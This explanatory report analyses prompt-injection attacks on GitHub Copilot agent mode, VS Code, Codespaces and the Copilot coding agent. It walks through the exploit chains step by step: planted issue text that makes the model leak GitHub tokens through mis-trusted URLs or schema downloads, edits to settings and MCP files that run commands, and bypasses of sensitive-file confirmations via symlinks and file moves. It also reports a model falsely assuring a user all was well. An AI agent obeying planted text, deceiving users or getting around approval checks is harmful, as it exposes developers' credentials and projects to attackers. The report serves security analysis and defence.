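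Persistent Security compares the flaw to Melissa, Code Red and SQL Slammer, which it describes as spreading without user intervention. Code Red and SQL Slammer did, by attacking servers directly, but Melissa, a 1999 email virus, needed people to open an attachment. Melissa is the better comparison because the Copilot attack also needs each new victim to do something. The US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly rated the attack as not automatable, though it rated the technical impact as total, in an assessment attached to the official CVE record, CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

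Melissa also needed its victims' help and still spread widely, so that need does not rule out a serious outbreak. An outbreak grows only if each infected developer infects more than one other on average, and neither researcher estimated that number. The worm was a credible danger, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that an attacker could run commands on a single machine.

### Disclosure and severity

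Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, possibly because GitHub's own tester had exploited the same immediate writes in late May by changing an MCP server's configuration. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 July and published the vulnerability on 12 August, which was Patch Tuesday, the day each month when it releases most of its security updates. Rehberger published his own account the same day.

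The advisory, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits Rehberger, Vervier and a third researcher, Ari Marzuk. Persistent Security had also reported the problem to Microsoft in June. It found that Duo, the assistant made by the rival code-hosting company GitLab, was vulnerable too, and reported this to GitLab the same month. According to Persistent Security, GitLab fixed Duo before opening its new agent platform to the public.

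Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 and rated it "Important". The attack is simple and the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine, but the victim has to trigger it. Microsoft calls the flaw remote code execution because the attacker is remote, but rates the attack as local because it takes place on the victim's computer.

Microsoft knew of no real attacks at the time and considered exploitation less likely. The independent list in Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) gives the same score and also records no exploitation. Some later coverage gives CVE-2025-53773 a score of 9.6 or traces it to hidden text in pull request descriptions. Both details match CamoLeak, so this coverage probably mixes up the two cases.

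### Which product Microsoft fixed in August

The CVE Program record lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Visual Studio, Microsoft's older and larger development environment for Windows, is a separate product from VS Code and has its own updates. Persistent Security names Visual Studio among the vulnerable products, but both researchers gave their demonstrations in VS Code.

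Rehberger wrote that the August Patch Tuesday release had fixed the problem. That date is clear for Visual Studio, but the VS Code fix appears to have come later. The current VS Code version on Patch Tuesday was 1.103, released on 7 August. Its release notes, VS Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), do not mention any new confirmation for file edits. On 25 August, GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced the article in which GitHub described Rehberger's and Vervier's findings. GitHub wrote then that a confirmation for sensitive files was "coming soon" and already available in Insiders, the test version of VS Code.

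The confirmation reached ordinary users in version 1.104, on 11 September 2025, according to VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). This was 30 days after Patch Tuesday and 74 days after Rehberger's report. GitHub (2025) announced it in its changelog the next day. Microsoft may have sent VS Code users a narrower fix earlier, in one of the small updates to version 1.103 or to the Copilot extension, but neither company's account describes one. If there was no earlier fix, VS Code users remained exposed for a month after the attack was publicly explained.

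Many companies find vulnerable software by comparing what they have installed with the products listed in CVE records. A company that used the record for CVE-2025-53773 this way would have found its old copies of Visual Studio but not its old copies of VS Code.

### Confirmation for sensitive files

Since version 1.104, agent mode has asked for the user's approval before editing certain files. By default, these are files in common system folders, anything outside the workspace, and dotfiles. Dotfiles are files and folders whose names begin with a dot, such as `.vscode`, and they often hold a program's configuration. Users can add other patterns, for example to cover a file of passwords. In Rehberger's attack, the approval request would appear at the third step, before the settings changed.

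The same release made the auto-approve setting harder to turn on. Microsoft said that people had been enabling it without thinking enough about the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. It renamed the setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and did not carry over anyone's old choice, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. VS Code now also displays a warning the first time the setting would take effect. The warning gives a developer who missed the change to the file a second chance to notice it. It also helps people who had turned the setting on themselves, because an attacker would not have needed to edit their settings.

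Rehberger had recommended a broader fix in which a person approves every change before the agent writes it to disk, as many other editors allow. Microsoft kept immediate writes as the default. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, edits awaiting review are already on disk, so running the application or its tests uses the changed files. This lets an agent test its work without stopping for approval at every edit, but it also means that the protection depends on the list of sensitive files. An ordinary test script, for instance, is not a dotfile, but an attacker's command inside it would run the next time the developer tested the project.

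The list did need to cover more than `settings.json`. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for further information, he identified several other files that Copilot could use to run code:

- `.vscode/tasks.json` defines tasks, such as building the project, each of which can run a command. A malicious task could wait there until the developer next started a build.
- In the MCP configuration, an attacker could add a fake server that was really malware. Version 1.103 had already introduced a partial defence, a dialog that asks the user to trust a server the first time it starts after a change.
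- Other coding agents often keep their settings in the project too. Copilot could add a command to another agent's list of approved commands, or give it a malicious MCP server, and the attack would then run through that agent.

The last of these is the hardest for Microsoft to prevent, because other companies decide where their agents keep settings and what those settings can do. The default rule for dotfiles helps when an agent follows the usual naming convention. Otherwise, the developer has to add the settings file to the list.

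The confirmation also applies only to supported edits. VS Code warns that terminal commands and other tools may still change a sensitive file, and that auto-approval can bypass the confirmation.

Researchers soon found ways around the confirmation, even for ordinary edits. Rehberger had noted that Copilot would create the settings file if the project lacked one. In November 2025, the VS Code advisory *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) disclosed that the check did not protect new files in the same way as existing ones, so injected text could still get a `.vscode/settings.json` past it and run code. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-62222, in version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension. A second advisory published the same day, also titled *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), covered another way around the check, which Microsoft closed by validating the file paths the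 model gives to the editing tools.

Microsoft rated CVE-2025-62222 as a network attack instead of a local one and kept every other base-score rating the same as in August. Under the CVSS formula, that one change raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8. The two flaws are so alike that the difference reflects how Microsoft classified them more than the danger to users. In May 2026, *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026) described another way to bypass the confirmation, using Copilot's tool for applying patches.

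## GitHub's own audit of agent mode

GitHub also had one of its own researchers attack agent mode in 2025. The Stack, a technology news site, identifies him as Michael Stepankin. He looked for ways to make the model do something harmful without VS Code showing an approval prompt, and found three. Two sent a GitHub token from his disk to an outside server, and the third started a program on his computer. GitHub published the results that August, after he and the VS Code team had worked on fixes.

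Stepankin began by checking the tools that VS Code gave the model for any that could run code or disclose confidential information. A tool's developer can include a function that asks the user for confirmation before the tool runs. Stepankin needed a sensitive tool that lacked this function or failed to ask when it should have.

For each exploit, he planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Copilot about the issue. VS Code always asked before running a tool from an MCP server, so a real user would normally have had to approve fetching the issue. But the user would have just asked about that issue, and the dialog didn't show what the model would do next.

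### An address that only looked trusted

The `fetch_webpage` tool lets the model request a page from any website. At the time, it needed approval only for sites outside VS Code's list of trusted domains. By default, the list covered the user's own machine and several Microsoft and GitHub domains, including `https://*.github.com`, where the asterisk is a wildcard.

In the address `https://example.com/.github.com/page`, the host is `example.com`, the part between the double slash and the next slash. The host determines where the request goes. The rest is the path, which the owner of example.com can choose freely. A program that parses the address checks the host and finds that it is not on the list. VS Code instead compared the address with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The asterisk could match `example.com/`, and `.github.com` came next, so VS Code trusted the address.

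This mistake is common enough that GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, checks for it. GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization* warns that searching an address for the name of an allowed host is "very prone to errors". GitHub's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames* describes a related check for patterns in which a dot accidentally matches any character. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, later turned out to have a similar flaw. It checked trusted domains with a function that looks only at the start of the text, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026).

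In Stepankin's demonstration, planted text led GPT-4o through several rounds of the agent loop. The model read a Copilot configuration file that contained a GitHub token, then added the token to a URL on his own domain that VS Code wrongly trusted. Fetching that URL sent the token to his server. Finally, following the planted text, the model told the user there was nothing to worry about.

The agent could also read the file containing the token without approval, although the token had little to do with summarising an issue. GitHub's list of improvements has since included a confirmation step for reading or writing files outside the workspace. This protects the token even if an attacker finds another way to send data out.

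GitHub did not give a CVE number for the flaw, but it is almost certainly CVE-2025-21264, the wildcard flaw that also led Microsoft to stop showing remote images in chat. The record credits an anonymous finder, so only the description supports the match. According to Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2025-21264* (2025), the flaw could expose a token. Microsoft scored it 7.1 on CVSS and knew of no real attacks. It fixed VS Code on 13 May and listed the Copilot Chat extension as affected five weeks later, so anyone who had updated only the editor had to check the extension too.

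The May fix made the fetch tool ask the user about every new address, trusted or not. In June, Microsoft added a warning about prompt injection to the confirmation dialog, according to the company's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025).

The older agent runtime has gone back to using the list for fetches, but in sessions that use the newer runtime, VS Code ties each approval to the exact host displayed. Approving `https://example.com` does not cover its subdomains, which leaves much less room for pattern-matching mistakes.

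### A browser for testing local sites

On 28 May 2025, fifteen days after the fetch fix, Stepankin leaked a token again, this time through Simple Browser, a browser panel inside VS Code. It was described as a tool for testing websites on the developer's own machine, but it also opened outside sites, and the model could use it without approval. The model read the token from the same file and opened a page on Stepankin's domain with the token in the URL.

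This exploit was simpler because it did not need an address that looked trusted. VS Code had guarded one tool that could contact an outside server, but not another that an attacker could use just as well.

VS Code isolated pages in Simple Browser with the `sandbox` directive of a Content Security Policy, which restricts what a page can do once it has loaded. This protected the editor from a hostile page but not the token, which had already reached the server in the request for the page.

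VS Code now asks for confirmation before Simple Browser opens a new address. GitHub did not say which version introduced the change.

Agents have since gained a much more capable browser. GitHub (2026) announced in July that Copilot's browser tools for VS Code were generally available and on by default. These tools let an agent click, type and run scripts on live websites. Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* explains that pages opened by the agent do not share cookies with the user's other tabs. This keeps the agent out of accounts the user is signed in to, but it would not have prevented the 2025 leak, because the token came from a file. Administrators can also restrict the domains that agent tools may reach, which could have blocked the request to Stepankin's server.

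### A changed MCP server that started at once

Some MCP servers run on a remote machine. Others are local programs, and VS Code starts them with a command from a configuration file. Anyone who can edit that file can therefore choose a command for VS Code to run. Stepankin used this to open the calculator:

1. He asked Copilot about an issue. The planted text told the model to edit the entry for GitHub's MCP server in his VS Code settings.
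2. The model called the editing tool, which saved the change to disk. The entry now named the calculator as the program to start.
3. The harness sent the result of the edit back to the model, and VS Code reloaded the MCP configuration.
4. VS Code started the supposed server, and the calculator opened before Stepankin could respond or review the edit.

The planted text also asked for a second issue, which gave the model a reason to use the altered server.

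An attacker could have achieved remote code execution by naming a harmful program instead of the calculator. CVE-2025-53773, which Rehberger described on Embrace The Red, also relied on edits that took effect immediately. But Stepankin did not need to turn on auto-approve or have the model request a terminal command, because VS Code started the program itself. He also edited the user's own settings, which are stored outside any project, while Rehberger edited a file inside the project.

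GitHub wrote in August that the agent could no longer edit files outside the workspace, but elsewhere in the same article it said the agent has to ask before doing so. VS Code's September release notes give the second version.

In July, Microsoft had already moved users' MCP entries from the general settings file to a separate `mcp.json`, which Microsoft's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025) presents as a way to organise configurations better. The move changed which file an attacker would have to edit, but did not by itself make the edit harder.

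In August, Microsoft addressed the exploit more directly by adding a dialog that asks the user to trust a changed server before it starts. The dialog no longer covers every server. According to VS Code's current security guidance, servers configured inside a project can start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the project. For those servers, the user's main chance to stop a malicious change by the agent is the confirmation required before the agent edits sensitive files, which researchers have repeatedly bypassed.

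### Why "keep" and "undo" came too late

Stepankin considered the MCP exploit easier to notice than the token leaks, because the edit appeared on screen with "keep" and "undo" buttons. But as in Rehberger's attack, the buttons appeared only after the file had changed on disk, when VS Code could already be acting on it. Undoing the edit would have restored the configuration but would not have closed the calculator.

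Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on this point. The tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* tells users that the agent's changes "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". The VS Code reference guide contradicts the tutorial and matches what Stepankin and Rehberger observed. Someone who believed the tutorial might leave a suspicious edit pending while deciding what to do, thinking it could not yet have any effect.

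### How the 2025 models responded

Stepankin could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. He judged Claude Sonnet 4 the best trained to resist, but he could still trick it reliably.

The models often ignored a malicious instruction at first, so he borrowed methods from jailbreaking. They seemed more likely to follow an instruction if it came with a true condition, such as one about the current date. Referring to other parts of the prompt also helped, as did imitating Copilot's system prompt with an extra instruction inserted in the middle. The harness still labelled the imitation as tool output, but the models tended to treat it like the real system prompt.

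These are one tester's observations of models from the first half of 2025. GitHub published no success rates or number of attempts, so it is unclear what "reliably" means, and the ranking is not a measured comparison. The results are weak evidence of how well the models in Copilot today resist injection.

Stepankin also noted that VS Code set the temperature to 0, which made successful exploits easier to reproduce. Temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of the next token. The model gives each possible token a score, *z*, and at temperature *T* the probability of choosing token *i* is

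*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the model chooses the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 100%. The formula cannot divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0 the software normally takes the highest-scoring token.

Consistent answers are useful for programming, but they also help an attacker, who can refine the planted text on a private copy of Copilot and expect a successful version to keep working. That version may still fail against a victim, whose prompt will contain different files and perhaps a different question. A temperature of 0 can also help the defender, because if the model ignores an injection in a particular prompt, sending exactly the same prompt again is unlikely to change the outcome.

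### GitHub's view of where defences belong

GitHub attributes prompt injection largely to the way prompts mix instructions with untrusted data. It says VS Code cannot control this, partly because users can choose among many models, including ones that run locally, each of which may be trained differently.

This is fair as far as training goes, but VS Code does control what enters the prompt and how the prompt describes it. For example, the text in the fetch exploit relied on a sentence that Copilot added after tool results, which the developers have since changed. The change may have broken that exploit, but it is a weak defence because the Copilot Chat extension has been open source since mid-2025, so an attacker can look up the new wording.

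If VS Code cannot stop the model from following hostile text, its more dependable defences have to limit what the model can do when it follows that text. All three of Stepankin's exploits led to changes in the code that handles tool calls. The new checks apply to any model the user chooses and do not depend on the model detecting an attack. Users can also switch off tools they don't need, and organisations can disable some features entirely. Without an editing tool, the model could not have made the MCP edit that way, but it also could not have edited any code. GitHub also recommends running the agent in a container or a Codespace to isolate it from the developer's machine.

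GitHub was also experimenting with designs that would rely less on the user's judgement. In a dual-LLM design, one model reads untrusted text but has no access to sensitive tools, while another uses the tools without reading that text. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Such a system could have marked the token in the token leaks as secret and refused to put it in a web address, even if the user had approved the site. GitHub did not report results from either approach.

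Most of the fixes added another question for the user to answer. GitHub hoped that better models might eventually let it ask fewer questions, but users would then depend more on the model's own resistance to injection, which was weak in 2025.

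## Codespaces opened from a malicious issue: RoguePilot and the patch-tool bypass

GitHub recommended Codespaces to isolate agent mode from the developer's machine. A Codespace provides that protection, but it contains a credential for the repository. In 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks that stole this credential. Both could start from a stranger's issue, and the maintainer only had to click a button on it.

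### The issue as the first prompt

GitHub's *VSCode Copilot agent mode in Codespaces* (2025) announced the "Code with Copilot Agent Mode" button on 11 April, shortly after agent mode reached the stable version of VS Code. The button appears beside an issue. Clicking it creates a Codespace, opens it in a new browser tab and starts agent mode with the issue's text as context. Copilot analyses the code and suggests changes without waiting for a question.

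Developers can also open a Codespace from a repository, a commit or a pull request. According to the cloud-security company Orca Security, opening one from a commit or pull request checks out the matching version of the files, while opening one from an issue immediately prompts Copilot with the issue's description.

In GitHub's 2025 tests, the user asked about an issue, the model fetched it with a tool, and the harness labelled the text as tool output. When a user clicks the button, the stranger's issue text replaces the user's request. The model can't ignore every instruction in the issue, because a maintainer who clicks the button wants Copilot to carry out what the issue describes. It has to distinguish the instructions that belong to the feature request from those that serve an attacker.

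Roi Nisimi of Orca Security tested this with an ordinary request for a dark mode, adding a line at the end that told Copilot to talk like a pirate. Copilot did so. Any maintainer would notice that line, but an attacker could hide it in an HTML comment. Orca Security's account implies that agent mode in Codespaces lacked the filter that removes such comments for the coding agent.

Workspace Trust was no obstacle either. VS Code trusts Codespaces automatically, so Copilot could start work on the issue at once.

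### RoguePilot: a link out of the workspace

Nisimi published the first of the two attacks as RoguePilot in February 2026. It targeted the GITHUB_TOKEN, an automatically issued credential that lets a Codespace act on a repository. The token is available in an environment variable (a named value that programs in the Codespace can read) and in a secrets file outside the repository's folder.

Copilot was not supposed to reach that file, because its file tools were restricted to the repository's folder. The software around the model enforced this limit regardless of the model's output. Nisimi tested how the limit worked by having Copilot create a dummy file named `etc/shadow` inside the workspace. On Linux, the real `/etc/shadow` holds the system's password hashes. Copilot created the dummy without approval because the check depended on the file's location, not its name.

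Nisimi got around the check with a symbolic link, a special file that contains the path of another file. A program that opens the link normally gets the other file's contents. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, stores only the path in the link, so an attacker can commit a link to a file that exists only on the victim's machine.

Copilot's path check did not follow links, so a link inside the workspace could expose a file outside it. For example, a repository in `/workspaces/shop` might contain a link called `/workspaces/shop/notes.txt` that points to `/home/sam/diary.txt`. If a program meant to read only inside `/workspaces/shop` just checks whether the requested path begins with that folder, `notes.txt` passes, and the operating system then follows the link and returns Sam's diary. A safer program first resolves the link to `/home/sam/diary.txt` and refuses to read it.

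The complete attack worked like this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request that contains a symbolic link to the secrets file. The attacker also files an issue that mentions the pull request and includes instructions for Copilot.
2. A maintainer clicks the button on the issue. The Codespace opens on the repository's main branch, and Copilot receives the issue's description.
3. Copilot runs a terminal command that checks out the pull request, which puts the link inside the workspace.
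4. Copilot reads the link with its ordinary file-reading tool. The path check passes, and the token enters the conversation.
5. Copilot creates a JSON file in the workspace and includes the token in a web address in that file. VS Code contacts the address, and the attacker reads the token in the server's log.

The checkout in step 3 looks reasonable because developers often mention a related pull request in an issue. But it changes files, and VS Code normally shows an approval prompt before running a terminal command that changes files. Orca Security presents the click on the button as the victim's only action and does not explain why no prompt stopped the command. If one did appear, the maintainer would have seen a routine request to check out a pull request from their own project.

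The order of events also bypassed a protection in Codespaces. According to GitHub's security guide for Codespaces, a Codespace created from someone else's fork (a personal copy of a repository) of a public project receives a token for the fork, with no write access to the original project beyond opening pull requests. GitHub also withholds the user's saved secrets from that Codespace. A stranger's pull request normally comes from a fork, so a maintainer who opened a Codespace directly from the malicious pull request would have exposed little. In RoguePilot, the maintainer opened the Codespace from an issue, so it received the full token for the main project before Copilot brought in the stranger's files.

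### Schema downloads as an exfiltration channel

A JSON schema is a separate document that lists the fields a JSON file may contain and the values they can take. Editors use schemas to mark mistakes and suggest field names. A JSON file can give the address of its schema in a `$schema` field, and VS Code can download the schema from there.

In Codespaces, this schema download was on by default. VS Code sent the request as soon as a file with a schema address existed, so Copilot only had to create the file. The attacker could add data to the end of the address, as Rehberger had done with images in 2024. This worked whether or not the server returned a real schema.

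Copilot only created a file inside the workspace, which needed no approval. The editor itself then contacted the server, as a convenience for the programmer, and the approval system did not treat this as a web request by the agent. The fetch tool had required approval for every new address since May 2025, but the attack never used it.

Nisimi and another researcher, Ari Marzouk, had already found the same weakness in Cursor, which responded by turning schema downloads off by default. *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explains that Cursor made the change because an agent that can edit JSON can cause a request to any address without confirmation.

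In *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, a request on the same forum, a Cursor user complains that turning the feature off removes suggestions and other help in JSON files. The user points out that VS Code has a better compromise, a list of domains from which it may download schemas. This lets programmers keep the schemas they use while VS Code refuses to contact unknown servers. VS Code has to match domains against the list correctly, though, which it failed to do with its list of trusted websites in 2025.

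### What the stolen token allowed

The token's permissions depend on who opened the Codespace. If that user has write access to the repository, the token can read and write to it, but if they have only read access, the token can only clone it. If the user has authorised the Codespace to work with other repositories, the token covers those too.

Strangers can usually file issues only in public repositories, where they can already read the code, so an attacker mainly gains from write access. An attacker who can push changes to a popular project can add malicious code that other people later install, and the changes will appear to come from the project itself. Orca Security therefore calls RoguePilot a supply-chain attack.

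It also describes the result as a full repository takeover, which may be an overstatement. GitHub's guide mentions read and write access to the repository but no administrative powers, such as changing its members. A project can also require a second person to approve changes to its main branch, which may stop an attacker from adding code there directly.

The token expires after a period meant to cover a typical working day. That gives an attacker ample time to copy a repository or push a change, and the change remains after the token expires.

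A maintainer's Codespace can also contain their saved development secrets, such as keys for outside services, because GitHub copies these into the environment if the user has write access to the repository. Nisimi demonstrated only the theft of the GITHUB_TOKEN, but the same weakness in the path check could have exposed any other secret in the linked file.

Codespaces offered less protection against this theft than against an attack on the developer's computer. GitHub runs each codespace on its own virtual machine and blocks incoming connections from the internet, but allows outgoing ones. A firewall like the Copilot coding agent's would have made the schema trick much harder, but developers use Codespaces for general programming and need to reach many websites from them.

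### What GitHub changed after RoguePilot

Orca Security reported the flaw to GitHub and says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it throughout the repair. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* reports that GitHub patched the flaw, while The Hacker News credits Microsoft with the patch. None of the three accounts gives a CVE, a date for the fix or a description of what changed.

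The details of the fix would matter to anyone judging how well it holds. GitHub controls the button and the Codespace's token, while the path check and the schema download are part of Copilot and VS Code. Fixing any one of these could have stopped Nisimi's exact attack without changing the others. For example, VS Code's list of trusted domains for schemas would have blocked the last step, but neither Orca Security nor GitHub connects that list with RoguePilot.

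Nisimi recommended that vendors treat issue and pull request text as untrusted, stop prompting agents automatically, and disable or heavily restrict schema downloads. Nisimi also recommended that agents never follow links out of the workspace, and that tokens have narrower permissions and expire sooner.

GitHub does not seem to have adopted the recommendation about automatic prompting, at least not quickly. In May 2026, the security researcher ahacker1 still described the button as opening a Codespace in which Copilot automatically acted on the issue's description. That account may be based on tests from weeks or months earlier, but ahacker1 did not mention any change in the behaviour.

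### The patch tool checked only one end of a move

An earlier attack by ahacker1 through the same button had achieved remote code execution. According to him, Microsoft responded by requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, such as edits to `.vscode/settings.json`. He then asked the security company Hacktron to look for a way to bypass the confirmation, and Hacktron found one in a tool that applies patches. He published the bypass on Hacktron's site on 13 May 2026.

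A patch identifies each file to change, the lines to remove and the lines that replace them. Copilot's patch format can also move a file to a new path in the same operation, which is useful when a programmer asks Copilot to rename a file and update its contents.

Before the tool applied a patch, VS Code listed the files involved and checked whether any of them needed the user's approval. The list included every file that the patch would add or edit, but if the patch would also move a file, the list included its old path but not the new one.

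Suppose a restaurant keeps its menu in `menu.txt` and has told VS Code to ask before anyone changes that file. A folder also contains `scrap.txt`, which needs no protection. Copilot submits a patch that changes the word "soup" in `scrap.txt` to "salad" and moves the result to `menu.txt`:

| Stage | Path the software looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation check | `scrap.txt` | Not a protected file, so no question appears |
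| Applying the patch | `scrap.txt`, then `menu.txt` | The new text replaces the menu |

The move could overwrite an existing file, so it worked even though `menu.txt` was already there. If Copilot had edited `menu.txt` directly, VS Code would have asked the user for approval first.

The patch tool called the shared function that asks for confirmation, but gave it an incomplete list of files. The code that read the patch to build that list did not handle file moves, while the separate code that applied the patch did. A reviewer looking for a missing confirmation call would have found the call in place and might well have looked no further.

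In ahacker1's demonstration, Copilot used a file move to change git's configuration. An ordinary git operation then ran the attacker's command and sent the Codespace's GITHUB_TOKEN to an outside server. He says an attacker could also overwrite files outside the workspace, such as shell configuration files, but his published example changed only files inside the workspace.

His account is not entirely clear about what the victim would see. He writes that the attack needs no further interaction after the click, but also that the user would probably approve one harmless-looking change to the editor's settings. If VS Code did ask about that change, a cautious maintainer could have stopped the attack there, although the dialog would not have shown the more dangerous edit to git's configuration.

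### A gap between check and use

Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In the textbook version, a program checks that a file is safe, and an attacker replaces the file before the program opens it. The attacker has to act in the short interval between the two steps, so such attacks can be hard to repeat.

ahacker1 uses the term for the patch-tool flaw, but there was no race to win. The patch stayed the same throughout, and the check failed every time because it left out the destination. This made the flaw easier to exploit than a typical TOCTOU bug. Once the model had submitted a suitable patch, the attacker did not need lucky timing.

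RoguePilot exploited a similar mismatch. Copilot's software checked the name of a link inside the workspace, but the operating system followed the link to a file outside the workspace. In both cases, the check was correct for the path it examined, but a different path determined what the tool would read or change.

### Who was exposed to the patch-tool bypass

The attack needed the patch tool, which only some of Copilot's models had. ahacker1 found that the attack worked best with GPT-4.1. It also worked with GPT-5 mini and Raptor mini, though more slowly, and Raptor mini was available only if the user had enabled it. The attack could not work with Claude Haiku, which did not have the tool.

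When the victim clicked the button, Copilot automatically chose a model based on the prompt. People without a paid Copilot subscription had only GPT models by default. Paying users might get a Claude model, and ahacker1 says the attack would then fail. To demonstrate the attack reliably, he recommended using an account with no Copilot licence or with every Claude model switched off.

Free users were therefore the most exposed, along with people at companies that had disabled Claude. Many maintainers of public projects work on them unpaid, so this group may have been large. Paying users could also have been vulnerable whenever Copilot chose a GPT model. ahacker1 gives no success rate for any model, so his account can't be used to estimate how often an attack on a randomly chosen maintainer would have worked.

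Claude users were protected by accident, because Copilot gave their models different editing tools that this bypass did not affect. Their protection does not show whether Claude would have resisted the planted instructions.

### Which CVEs the attacks received

ahacker1 does not give a CVE for his earlier exploit or for the bypass, and does not say which release fixed either. Microsoft's records contain likely matches. They credit a researcher named Alexander Tan for two flaws, and GitLab's *Ask a hacker* (2024) identifies ahacker1 as Alexander Siyou Tan.

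| CVE | Published | Credit | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62222 | 11 November 2025 | Anonymous | An attacker's issue runs commands when the user enables a mode on it | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2026-21523 | 10 February 2026 | Alexander Tan and an anonymous finder | A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, reached through prompt injection | VS Code 1.109.2 and Copilot Chat 0.37.1 |
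| CVE-2026-41109 | 12 May 2026 | Alexander Tan | A way past the path checks that protect sensitive files | VS Code 1.119.1 |

The earlier exploit is probably CVE-2025-62222, the flaw in which the confirmation did not properly cover newly created files. Microsoft's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) says that an attacker could file an issue in the user's repository and that the user had to enable "a particular mode" on it. This closely matches the button, and it also explains why Microsoft rated the flaw as a network attack but CVE-2025-53773 as a local one. However, the finder is anonymous, and ahacker1's description of the repair could also refer to the original confirmation, which Microsoft had introduced two months earlier.

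Two Microsoft records may describe the bypass. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the February record, puts the flaw in the same technical category that ahacker1 uses. *CVE-2026-41109 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* is closer in substance. It describes a way around the safeguards that check which files may change and require approval for sensitive locations. Microsoft published it the day before ahacker1's post, and researchers often wait for a fix before they publish. But according to this record, the victim has to open a malicious package file in Visual Studio, not click a button on an issue.

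The May record is the better match, but neither Microsoft nor ahacker1 confirms it. Either way, VS Code 1.119.1 or later should include both fixes, which Microsoft released before the post appeared. In its records for all three flaws, Microsoft lists no known attacks and rates exploitation as less likely.

### Checking the final path in every tool

Microsoft's confirmation rule for sensitive files was sensible, and the patch tool was connected to it. The rule failed because the tool did not supply the file's final path for checking. Such a rule protects a file only if every tool that can write to the file applies the rule to the final path.

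To find that path, the software has to turn a relative path into a full one, resolve any `..` (the folder above), and follow symbolic links. If an operation moves a file, the software has to check both the source and the destination, because the move changes both. It should do all of this in the code that performs the write, or at least use the same parsed request for the check and the write, so that a programmer who adds a feature to the patch format cannot easily forget to add it to the check.

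A small gap remains if another program can change a link after the check. A more careful design opens the file first, checks which file it has opened, and then reads or writes. This takes more work and may not be the most urgent fix for an agent that can also change files through terminal commands.

Microsoft has repaired path checks in Copilot and VS Code several times. In November 2025, it described another bypass of the protection for sensitive files, in which an attacker with access to a repository placed a malicious file there and waited for someone to ask Copilot to review it. *CVE-2026-45482* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records a path-traversal flaw that Microsoft published in June 2026, less than a month after the patch-tool post. Path traversal uses a specially written path to get outside a permitted folder. The flaw affected VS Code versions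 before 1.123.2 and had a CVSS score of 8.4.

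## The coding agent on GitHub: a planted backdoor and stolen tokens

The Codespaces attacks worked partly because agent mode had a maintainer's token and an open internet connection. The Copilot coding agent, released in public preview in May 2025, has tighter limits on both. Researchers still used hidden text in issues to make it plant a backdoor in a web application and, in a separate attack, publish access tokens.

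### From an assigned issue to a pull request

The coding agent runs on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs, such as testing new code, on temporary machines called runners. A typical task goes like this:

1. Someone with write access assigns an issue to Copilot. They can also give it a task in Copilot Chat or mention it in a pull request comment.
2. GitHub's software combines the issue's title and description with other context and sends the result to the model.
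3. The model works through the agent loop on the runner. It reads the code, edits files, and runs commands and tests. GitHub's scanners check the new code for vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and dependencies with known flaws, and the agent tries to fix what they find.
4. The agent pushes its commits, or saved sets of changes, to its own branch and opens a pull request that describes them. Reviewers can mention Copilot in a comment to ask for further changes.

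The agent runs commands without asking for approval each time, whereas agent mode often asks. People choose which issue to assign beforehand and whether to merge the result afterward. To help them trace a change, GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who started the task as co-author, and links the commit to a log of the session.

According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, Actions workflows (the automated jobs defined in a repository) do not run on the agent's pull request until someone with write access approves them. If the project requires an approving review before a merge, the person who requested the work cannot provide it.

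On a public project, a maintainer may assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote. The issue's text then takes the place of a user's request, as with the Codespaces button.

### What the firewall allows

The firewall compares the address of each outgoing request with an allowlist. It always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to communicate with GitHub. By default, it also permits hosts on a recommended list, which includes the main download sites for operating-system packages, software containers and programming-language libraries. Without these sites, the agent often couldn't install what a project needs to run its tests.

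GitHub announced in July 2025 that repositories could add their own hosts, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off (*Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). In April 2026 it extended these controls to whole organisations but left the defaults unchanged (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, giving the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This could alert a maintainer to an attempted attack. But a request to an allowed host produces no warning, even if the host is serving an attacker's file.

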